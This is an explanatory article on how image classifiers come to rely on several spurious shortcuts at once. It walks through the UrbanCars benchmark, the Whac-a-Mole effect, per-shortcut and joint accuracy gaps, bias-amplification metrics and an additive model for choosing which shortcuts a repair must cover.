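# Mitigating several shortcuts at once in image classifiers

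## What it means for a classifier to rely on several shortcuts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "sheep". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which chain together many simple calculations. Training adjusts the numerical weights in these calculations until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. The examples don't mark which part of the picture the label refers to, so the network can learn to use any visual cue that helps predict the label. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects this failure and many others. In another, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital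 a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The grass and the token are *shortcuts*, visual cues that predict the label in the training images but are not what the label means. An ordinary test does not expose them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or use the position. All three give the right answers on new pictures from the same source, so a high score does not show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

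### How ordinary training picks up a shortcut

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ assigns each training image a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little probability, and ERM looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average of this number as small as possible over the $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

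$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The formula contains no term for the background or any other cue. If a cue nearly always agrees with the label and is easier to learn than the object itself, a classifier trained with ERM will rely on the cue more than on the object, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. The few images in which the cue is misleading barely change the average loss.

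The best-known demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land; of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, a figure called *worst-group accuracy*. It classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so its training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either.

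LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use a proof for a small two-layer network to explain why a network relies on the easy cue when it has the capacity to learn the right one. Their inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is useful alone, while the third entry equals the label in almost all examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that carries out ERM in practice, learns to use the third entry first, exponentially fast, and this then holds back learning of the true rule. Even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, the network ends up right on nearly every example where the third entry agrees with the label and wrong on nearly every example where it disagrees. The proof requires the share of disagreeing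 examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, which is closer to most image datasets, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence of a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns the true rule too but does not forget the shortcut.

Collecting more images helps up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that picks the rule with the lowest total cost

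$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write down rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training images, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few images the first term dominates and a simple shortcut is the cheapest choice. With more images, a more complicated rule based on the object itself can pay for its own description. With more still, the learner may move on to something even more complicated and slightly more predictive, such as a large collection of arbitrary watermarks that betray where each picture came from. That last rule fails as soon as the pictures come from somewhere new. So a larger dataset can remove one shortcut and make another worth learning.

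It also matters which part of the network relies on the shortcut. The *backbone*, which is nearly all of an image network, turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. The *last layer* is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. On images of birds against a plain grey background, the same networks reached 94%, compared with 95.5% for networks trained on grey backgrounds. The backbone had therefore learned to recognize birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to background features.

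This finding is useful for repair because the last layer is quick to retrain, but it does not hold in every setting. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In experiments without that pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the true cue from the backbone in most settings, but not reliably when a perfect shortcut competed with a much harder true cue (handwritten zeros and ones above small photographs of cars and trucks). *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds a theoretical result for linear networks, with experiments on larger ones: networks learn shortcut features faster, and those features still contribute more to the output once training has converged. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the full explanation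 remains open.

### Two shortcuts at once: UrbanCars

Waterbirds has one deliberately added shortcut, and much of the research has studied only the single-shortcut case. Hill and colleagues, for example, define their problem so that each image has exactly one spurious feature. Photographs rarely contain just one. ImageNet classifiers were already known to rely on texture and background when Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found another cue in the same data. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has one. Networks had learned to associate watermarks with cardboard boxes.

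Nobody has labelled ImageNet for these cues, so it is awkward to use in controlled experiments. Li and colleagues therefore also built UrbanCars, a dataset with exactly two planted shortcuts, which is the running example from here on. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background scene, and a second object on the right. The task is to classify the car's body type as urban (sedans, hatchbacks) or country (trucks, vans). The background is also either urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or country (a forest road, a field road), as is the second object (a fire hydrant or stop sign is urban, a cow or horse is country). The parts come from three existing photo collections, and a script pastes them together.

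An *attribute* is the recorded value of a possible shortcut in one image, for example background = urban. An image is *aligned* with a shortcut if the cue points to the image's true class, and *conflicting* if it points to another class. An image of a truck in an alley next to a cow is aligned with the object shortcut and conflicts with the background shortcut.

In the training set, each shortcut agrees with the body type 95% of the time. The two do so independently: among cars of one class, knowing that the background is the usual one says nothing about whether the object is. Writing $y$ for the body type, $b$ for the background and $c$ for the object,

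$$P(b = y \mid y) = P(c = y \mid y) = 0.95, \qquad P(b, c \mid y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(c \mid y).$$

Because the alignments are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images with each of the four alignment patterns. The training set has 8,000 images, half urban cars and half country cars, so the shares correspond to the following counts.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Images per class | A country car with this pattern |
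|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 | truck, forest road, cow |
| conflicting | aligned | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 | truck, alley, cow |
| aligned | conflicting | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 | truck, forest road, fire hydrant |
| conflicting | conflicting | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 | truck, alley, fire hydrant |

Each pattern occurs in both classes, so the data fall into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 *intersection groups*, each containing the images that share one combination of class, background and object. The bottom row shows the two *fully conflicting* groups, in which every shortcut indicates the wrong class. Together they contain 20 of the 8,000 images. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set, and those 20 images would do very little to correct it.

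The 0.25% figure depends on both the 95% agreement rate and the assumption that the shortcuts are independent. If two shortcuts each agree with the label in 95% of images, both could conflict with it in anywhere from 0% to 5% of images. The shortcuts are probably not independent in real scenes, since fire hydrants stand on city streets. Both cues would then tend to mislead on a truck photographed in town, and images with only one misleading cue would be rarer than in UrbanCars. The number of informative images in a dataset therefore depends on how the shortcuts occur together as well as on the strength of each one.

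The eight groups are the same size in the validation and test sets. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports 1,000 images in each set, or 125 per group. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, chose the benchmark as one of their two main datasets because it allows tests with one cue or several.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

Reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another. Li and colleagues saw this in many of the repair methods they tested and called it the *Whac-a-Mole effect*, after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up.

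Suppose a classifier adds up points and answers "country car" if the total is positive and "urban car" if it is negative. It is given a photo of a truck in an alley next to a cow. The truck's shape earns +2, the cow +2 and the alley −3, so the total is +1 and the classifier correctly answers "country car". An engineer then notices that the classifier relies on cows and retrains it until nearby objects add no points. The same photo now scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier labels the truck an urban car. The alley still counts for −3, but the cow's points no longer offset part of it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes this cause of error as a loss of accidental support. If the engineer measures only how much the classifier relies on nearby objects, the retraining will look like a success.

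### What a method needs to be told

How an engineer can deal with both cues depends on what is known about them. Li and colleagues sort existing methods by the information about shortcuts that each requires, and this ordering can be reduced to three cases, depending on what the engineer knows.

In the most favourable case, annotators have recorded the value of every shortcut in every training image. These annotations are called *group labels* because, together with the class, they identify each image's intersection group. Training can then give rare groups more weight or draw equally many images from each group. With two classes and $k$ shortcuts that each take two values, annotators must supply $k$ labels per image, and there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. The rarest groups also shrink as the number of shortcuts grows. In UrbanCars, adding a third independent shortcut of the same strength would leave,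 on average, one training image out of 8,000 in which all three shortcuts point to the wrong class.

More often an engineer knows the types of shortcut, such as backgrounds or watermarks, but has no labels for them. Methods for this situation use *edits*, also called targeted augmentations, which change the suspected shortcut in an image and are meant to keep the image's label true. For example, an edit might move a car to a different background or stamp a random watermark on a picture. These methods need one kind of edit per shortcut, and that number grows far more slowly than the number of groups. But somebody has to name each shortcut and find a way to edit it, and an edit that accidentally damages the object teaches the network a wrong label. A set of edits also protects only against the shortcuts it addresses, which are called its *coverage*. Alavi assumes that real data contain some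 shortcuts outside this coverage.

In the third state, we suspect that shortcuts exist but know nothing else about them. Many methods for this case use an algorithm to guess the missing group labels, and these guesses are called *pseudo-labels*. The training data alone cannot justify the guesses, because two different processes can produce exactly the same images and labels but differ in which cue will stay reliable, a result from earlier work that Alavi restates. In the stars and moons example, nothing in the pictures made shape the right answer and position the wrong one. Every method in this state therefore relies on an outside assumption, commonly that shortcuts are whatever the network learns first. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem supports this assumption for a single, very strong shortcut, but does not settle what happens when a network learns two shortcuts at different times.

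Real projects can fall between these states, such as when a dataset has background labels but no object labels. Published comparisons can too, when methods that train without group labels still use group information for validation. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that the methods of their day that inferred group labels for training still tuned their settings on a validation set with many minority-group images. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training. For methods that don't use shortcut labels in training, they computed this accuracy over all eight groups, which requires labels for both shortcuts. Anyone choosing a method has to consider what information it requires for both training and validation, and how the work of supplying that information grows with each additional shortcut.

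## Measuring reliance on each shortcut, separately and together

Anyone repairing a classifier needs one measurement per shortcut and another for all the shortcuts together, taken before and after the repair. UrbanCars makes this easy because every test image comes with its attribute values. Write $A_{++}$ for the accuracy on images where background and object both agree with the car, $A_{-+}$ where only the background conflicts, $A_{+-}$ where only the object conflicts, and $A_{--}$ where both do. *Training-mix accuracy* weights these four numbers by how common each pattern is in the training set:

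$$A_{\text{mix}} = 0.9025\,A_{++} + 0.0475\,A_{-+} + 0.0475\,A_{+-} + 0.0025\,A_{--}.$$

Li and colleagues then define one gap per shortcut and a joint gap:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{bg}} = A_{-+} - A_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \text{Gap}_{\text{obj}} = A_{+-} - A_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \text{Gap}_{\text{both}} = A_{--} - A_{\text{mix}}.$$

Zero is best, and a large negative gap means that accuracy collapses when the cue misleads. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the eight intersection groups $g$, where $n_g$ is the number of test images in the group and $\hat y_i$ the predicted class:

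$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

A ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) trained with ERM has a training-mix accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy is 15.3 points lower (82.3%) when only the background is misaligned with the class, 11.2 points lower (86.4%) when only the object is, and 69.2 points lower (28.4%) when both are. Training-mix accuracy is a weighted average of these three accuracies and the accuracy on fully aligned images, which works out to 99.2%.

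The joint gap is far larger than the two single gaps combined, which sum to −26.5. When only the background misleads, the object still points to the right class, which keeps many images from being misclassified. A single gap therefore measures reliance on one cue while the other cue is helping. Someone who measured only the single gaps would conclude that this classifier copes fairly well, although it does worse than a coin toss when both cues mislead.

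Gaps also need to be interpreted alongside the training-mix accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random has gaps of zero. With 250 test images per pattern, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so small differences mean little.

Published averages need a similar check. Wang and Lu report that ERM on UrbanCars has an average accuracy of 94.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.7%. With that worst-group accuracy, an unweighted average over eight equal-sized groups could be at most 93.5%, so their average must use other weights or group sizes. Baselines also differ widely between studies of the same dataset. Wang and Lu report a worst-group accuracy of 45.8% for a ResNet-50 alone, while the figure from Li and colleagues' experiment can be at most 28.4%. A mitigation method should therefore be compared with an ERM baseline from the same study.

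### Repairs that know about only one shortcut

Li and colleagues tested four repair methods using labels for only one of two shortcuts. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Domain-independent training learns a separate output layer for each value of the labelled attribute. Subsampling discards images until all labelled groups are the same size, and last-layer retraining refits only the final classifier on balanced data. The researchers also used the same labels to decide when to stop training, so neither the training nor the choice of stopping point could account for the unlabelled shortcut.

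| Labels for | Method | Training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | ERM | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| background | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| background | Domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| background | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
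| object | ERM | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| object | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| object | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| object | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

(ERM does not use the labels in training. Its two rows differ only in the labels that determined when to stop.)

All eight mitigations narrowed the gap for the labelled shortcut and widened the gap for the other. Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap from −14.6 to −4.2, but the object gap grew from −11.3 to −26.9. The joint gap still narrowed, from −68.5 to −56.5.

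Worst-group accuracy misses this kind of damage because the worst group is usually one of the two fully conflicting groups. Converting some of the gaps back into accuracies makes the problem easier to see.

| Method and labels | Both aligned | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Group DRO | 97.8 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
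| Domain-independent | 96.1 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| ERM (object) | 99.2 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 28.8 |
| Subsampling (object) | 96.3 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |

Subsampling with object labels raised accuracy on fully conflicting images from 28.8% to 30.7%, but lowered it from 82.2% to 32.9% on images where only the background conflicts. Those images are 19 times as common in the training mix as fully conflicting ones. Reporting only the worst case would show a small gain or no change and miss this drop. After subsampling, the object hardly affects the network's accuracy, but the network's answer depends almost entirely on the background.

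The number of images left after subsampling helps explain this. Each class has only 200 training images with a conflicting object, so balancing the four combinations of class and object leaves about 800 of the 8,000 images. The object no longer predicts the class in this smaller set, but the background still matches the class 95% of the time. Only about 40 images with a conflicting background remain to correct a network that relies on the background, down from 400.

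A wider gap does not always mean that the network relies more on the cue. Under ERM, in the background-label experiment, changing the object from aligned to conflicting lowers accuracy by about 13 points when the background is aligned and 54 when it conflicts, or 33 on average. Domain-independent training reduces the average drop to 28 points, even though the object gap more than doubles. Most of that wider gap comes from losing the accuracy that the background had incidentally added. Group DRO raises the average drop to about 41 points, and subsampling with object labels raises the average drop from a conflicting background from 37 to 64. In those two cases, the networks came to depend more on the unlabelled cue. Distinguishing greater reliance from lost support requires the accuracies on all four patterns, so evaluations should include them when the necessary labels are available.

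### A single score for many attributes: Scaled Bias Amplification

The number of patterns doubles with each additional two-valued shortcut, which makes a single summary score attractive. Measures of *bias amplification* quantify how far a classifier's predictions exaggerate the association between attributes and classes. An earlier measure of this type, Multi-Attribute Bias Amplification, covers every pair of a combination of attribute values $m$ and a class $g$. It compares the share of training images with $m$ that belong to $g$ against the share of test images with $m$ that the classifier assigns to $g$. It excludes pairs whose training share is no higher than an even split among the classes.

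Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, find two faults in this measure. First, it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, although a share computed from a handful of images is mostly noise. They tried dropping combinations below a minimum count and weighting combinations by their frequency in training. Neither change fixes the second fault, that the measure compares test predictions with training data. In UrbanCars, 99.7% of the training images with an urban background and an urban object show an urban car (3,610 of 3,620). In the balanced test set the share is 50%, so even a perfect classifier would appear to differ from the training association by almost 50 points.

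This distorted the scores in Dwivedi and colleagues' experiments on FB-CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which digit colour and background colour are both shortcuts. When each colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, an ordinary network classified 25.5% of unbiased test images correctly and a repaired one 74.6%. But the earlier measure gave the ordinary network the better score, 14.54 against 26.66 (lower is better).

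*Scaled Bias Amplification* (SBA) uses only test data. For each combination $m$, let $\text{pred}_{g,m}$ be the share of its test images that the classifier assigns to class $g$, and $\text{act}_{g,m}$ the share that truly belong to $g$. With $n_m$ test images in combination $m$, $|G|$ classes, $|M|$ combinations and a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|M|} \sum_{g,\,m} \frac{\left|\text{pred}_{g,m} - \text{act}_{g,m}\right|}{\sqrt{n_m + \epsilon}}.$$

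A perfect classifier now scores zero whatever the training data. On FB-CMNIST, the ordinary network's score rose from 0.265 at 90% agreement between colour and digit to 0.611 at 95% and 1.077 at 99%. The formula cannot give a score above 1 when calculated from proportions, so the published values are presumably in percentage points.

The UrbanCars accuracies above show how SBA behaves, assuming accuracy is the same for both classes within each pattern. Among test images with an urban background and an urban object, the ERM network classifies about 85% of the cars as urban, although only half are. Where the two cues disagree, it classifies about 52% as urban. It gets roughly 16% of those images wrong, but mistakes in opposite directions nearly cancel, and SBA measures only the net difference. After subsampling with object labels, the average difference between the predicted and actual shares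 of urban cars grows from about 19 points to 32. SBA would therefore reveal the failure that worst-group accuracy does not show, although the total would not identify the background as the cause.

The weighting is harder to defend. Dwivedi and colleagues want to stop noise in rare combinations from dominating the score, but dividing by $\sqrt{n_m}$ gives those combinations more weight. The noise in a share is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_m}$, so its contribution after weighting is proportional to $1/n_m$. The score also depends on the size of the test set, so doubling every group lowers SBA by about 30% even if the classifier behaves identically. SBA is best used to compare classifiers on one fixed test set, with the individual differences reported beside it.

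### Testing images that have no attribute labels

ImageNet has no attribute labels, so tests on it change a cue and measure the effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W to measure reliance on the watermark shortcut they had found. They overlaid a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated several times, on the centre of every validation image. Networks respond to it even though its text differs from the watermarks in the training images, apparently because the presence of a watermark matters more than its wording.

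The *ImageNet-W gap* is the accuracy with the watermark minus the accuracy without it. The *carton gap* is the same difference for the carton class alone, where the watermark should have no effect but actually helps. With the watermark, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points across all images, which suggests that part of the overall fall has another cause, such as the watermark covering the object. The carton gap is therefore more specific evidence of a shortcut than the ImageNet-W gap.

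Three companion tests cover texture and background:

- *Stylized ImageNet* repaints each photograph in the style of an artwork, which changes the texture and mostly keeps the shapes. The gap is the fall in accuracy from ordinary ImageNet.
- *ImageNet-R* contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and the gap is the fall from ordinary photographs of the same classes.
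- *ImageNet-9* sorts objects into nine broad categories and pastes them onto new backgrounds. The gap is the fall from backgrounds taken from the same category to backgrounds taken at random.

A ResNet-50 with its last layer retrained on ImageNet had gaps of −69.4 on Stylized ImageNet, −56.2 on ImageNet-R and −5.2 on ImageNet-9. These gaps can't be used to rank the shortcuts, since repainting an entire image is a much more drastic change than swapping its background. They also aren't consistent between studies. Wang and Lu report a 14.1-point fall on ImageNet-9 for a ResNet-50, nearly three times Li and colleagues' figure. The suite also has no equivalent of the joint gap, which accounted for most of the failure on UrbanCars, because none of its tests is designed to make two chosen cues mislead at once.

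Wang and Lu also offer a way to measure two cues jointly on individual images. For each UrbanCars picture they made one copy with a background of the opposite type, one without the second object, and one with both changes. Let $p$ be the classifier's output probabilities on the original picture, $p^{-}$ its output on an altered copy, and $p'$ its output on the original after a repair. The *normalized cue residual* is

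$$\text{NCR} = \frac{\text{JS}(p',\, p^{-})}{\text{JS}(p,\, p^{-})},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A residual of 1 means that the repair has brought the prediction no closer to the one without the cue, and 0 means that the two match. The repair in this experiment replaces some of the network's internal features at the location of the cue while it processes an image, and leaves the original classifier's weights unchanged.

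| Cue corrected | Background residual | Object residual | Joint residual | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47.7% |
| background | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 68.1% |
| object | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 65.8% |
| background, then object | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 80.1% |

The joint residual clearly shows that correcting the background alone is an incomplete repair, because more than half of the joint distance remains. Wang and Lu also interpret the rise from 1.00 to 1.05 as a small Whac-a-Mole effect, and report that the other cue's residual rose by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of single-cue corrections. That inference is weaker because the copy used to compute the object residual still has its original background. Removing the background's influence can therefore move a prediction away from the prediction for that copy, even if reliance on the object stays the same.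 A cleaner test would remove the background from both pictures and then compare the predictions with and without the object. The measurement also requires altered copies that leave the car intact, which are easy to make for UrbanCars but much harder for ordinary photographs.

### Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that training on far larger collections than ImageNet did not eliminate reliance on shortcuts. The models they tested included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. CLIP had smaller gaps for all three cues than a similar-sized network trained on ImageNet, but a watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 points. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web-scraped collection used to train some versions of CLIP,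 so the larger dataset contained the same shortcut.

Other models improved on one cue and got worse on another. SWAG was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When only its last layer was trained on ImageNet, it cut the ImageNet-R gap from −50.4 to −19.8 but widened the background gap from −5.4 to −10.4.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. The models classified UrbanCars images using descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car". They were not trained on UrbanCars, so any reliance on backgrounds or objects came from pretraining.

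Of the models that did well on UrbanCars and also ranked near the top on a single-shortcut test, the best was a version of SigLIP, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on UrbanCars. Using an existing pretrained model is therefore a serious alternative to repairing one trained on biased data. But ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing one. The SigLIP model scores 83.1% on ImageNet, and another model that scores 83.0% had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.2% on UrbanCars.

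Model size was little help in predicting worst-group accuracy either. Sarridis and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, and 0.05 on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 on UrbanCars, where it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

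Breaking the results down by alignment pattern gives a likely reason.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| both cues aligned | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models are more accurate mainly where at least one cue helps, while models trained on more data tend to be more accurate on every pattern. How strongly accuracy relates to model size depends on the wording of the descriptions. With 80 alternative templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, so it is safer to call the relationship weak than absent.

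The quality of the training data also seems to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering alone, but the averages also mix different model designs. In their comparisons between matched designs, filtered data also gave better results, but these comparisons don't establish the full 25-point difference. All the models they tested are public and have at most 3.6 billion parameters, so the findings may not extend to the largest commercial systems.

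## Deciding which shortcuts must be covered

Each shortcut that a repair covers requires labels or edits, so an engineer needs to know which ones can be left out. Alavi works this out for a simplified classifier that adds up points for each cue, like the one that misclassified the truck in the alley. The points in that example were arbitrary, but Alavi derives them from how often each cue is right in the training images. This makes it possible to calculate which images a partial repair will make the classifier get right and which it will make it get wrong.

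### An additive rule

Each image in the model has one *core feature*, the feature that the label describes (the car's shape in UrbanCars), and $k$ shortcuts. The two classes are equally common. The core feature indicates the true class with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$. Within each class, the core feature and the shortcuts vary independently of one another, as the background and object do in UrbanCars.

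Suppose a cue that is right 95% of the time points to "country car". The odds in favour of a country car are then 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The odds from several independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The *salience* of a cue is this logarithm:

$$s_c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

A cue's salience is 0 if the cue is right half the time, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 3.89 at 98%. With unlimited data, logistic regression, a linear classifier that minimizes the usual classification loss, gives each cue exactly this many points. This is because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and here the true log-odds are a sum that a linear classifier can reproduce.

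To *cover* a shortcut is to train on images in which its value is random. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, so its salience drops to zero, while the other cues keep theirs. Now take a group of images in which the core feature points the right way and a set $F$ of shortcuts conflicts. If $U$ is the set of shortcuts that remain uncovered, the group's *margin*, meaning the total score in favour of the true class, is

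$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \in U,\; j \notin F} s_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in U,\; j \in F} s_j.$$

The classifier gets the group right exactly when this number is positive, meaning that the core feature and the uncovered aligned shortcuts together outweigh the uncovered conflicting ones.

Networks often fit their training images perfectly, and Alavi proves the same rule for a version of that case. If the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts predict the label correctly in every training example, their log-odds are infinite, but under gradient descent their weights still converge to fixed proportions. A cue's salience is then the square of its magnitude in the input. Prominence matters here because all the cues are equally reliable.

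### An example with two shortcuts

Suppose the car's shape predicts the class correctly 90% of the time, and the background and the co-occurring object each do so 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars.

| Covered | Both aligned | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.09 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.69 |
| object | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| background and object | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

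The truck in an alley next to a cow is misclassified again, because covering the object removes the cow's 2.94 points and lowers the margin from 2.20 to −0.75. The worst group's margin has improved from −3.69 to −0.75, but it is still negative. That group's accuracy therefore hasn't changed, and so far the repair has only lowered accuracy elsewhere.

When no shortcut is covered, the classifier predicts the class indicated by at least two of the three cues: the car's shape, the background and the object. Once the object is removed, it follows the background whenever the background and the car's shape conflict. Li and colleagues' subsampling with object labels had much the same result, but the network's reliance on the background also grew.

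When the core feature is more reliable, covering one shortcut can be enough. If the car's shape is right 98% of the time, the worst group has a margin of 3.89 − 5.89 = −2.00 with neither shortcut covered. Covering either one raises the margin to 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95, which puts every group on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Covering shortcuts also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because each covered shortcut is a cue that was usually right. With the 90% core, the classifier's accuracy on the training mix works out to 98.8% with nothing covered, 95.0% with the object covered and 90.0% with both covered.

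### When a repair helps, and when it backfires

The lowest margin always belongs to the images in which every uncovered shortcut conflicts:

$$M_{\text{worst}} = s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j.$$

Covering another shortcut removes a term from the sum, so this margin rises with every repair. Worst-group accuracy can therefore stay the same or improve as coverage grows, but it cannot fall. Individual groups have no such protection. If shortcut $j$ is aligned in a group, covering it lowers that group's margin by $s_j$, and the group goes from right to wrong exactly when

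$$0 < M(F) \le s_j.$$

In the model, the Whac-a-Mole effect occurs when a group was classified correctly only because of the margin that the newly covered shortcut had supplied.

Mitigation only needs to cover enough shortcuts that the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered ones, $s_c > \sum_{j \in U} s_j$. The smallest sufficient set is found by covering shortcuts from most to least salient until this condition holds. In one of Alavi's simulations, the core feature is right 80% of the time (salience 1.39) and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time (2.94, 1.99 and 0.41). Covering only the strongest shortcut makes the classifier get two groups wrong that it previously got right, and worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Covering the two strongest makes it classify every group correctly, so the third can be left uncovered.

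Unequal classes can increase the number of shortcuts that must be covered. If only one car in five is a country car, a classifier trained on that mix starts with 1.39 points in favour of "urban". The 98% core feature with one covered shortcut had only 0.95 points to spare, so country cars whose shortcuts all point to "urban" would be misclassified by 0.44 points, and the second shortcut would need covering too.

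The share of training images edited also matters. If a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of images and an engineer randomizes it in only half of them, it still agrees in 72.5% and keeps a salience of 0.97. In simulations of such partial editing, only 35% of the predicted harms to individual groups occurred, compared with 98.4% when every image was edited. The remaining shortcut still helps the classifier on groups where it agrees with the label, but still misleads it on groups where it conflicts.

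### Testing the rule on cats and dogs

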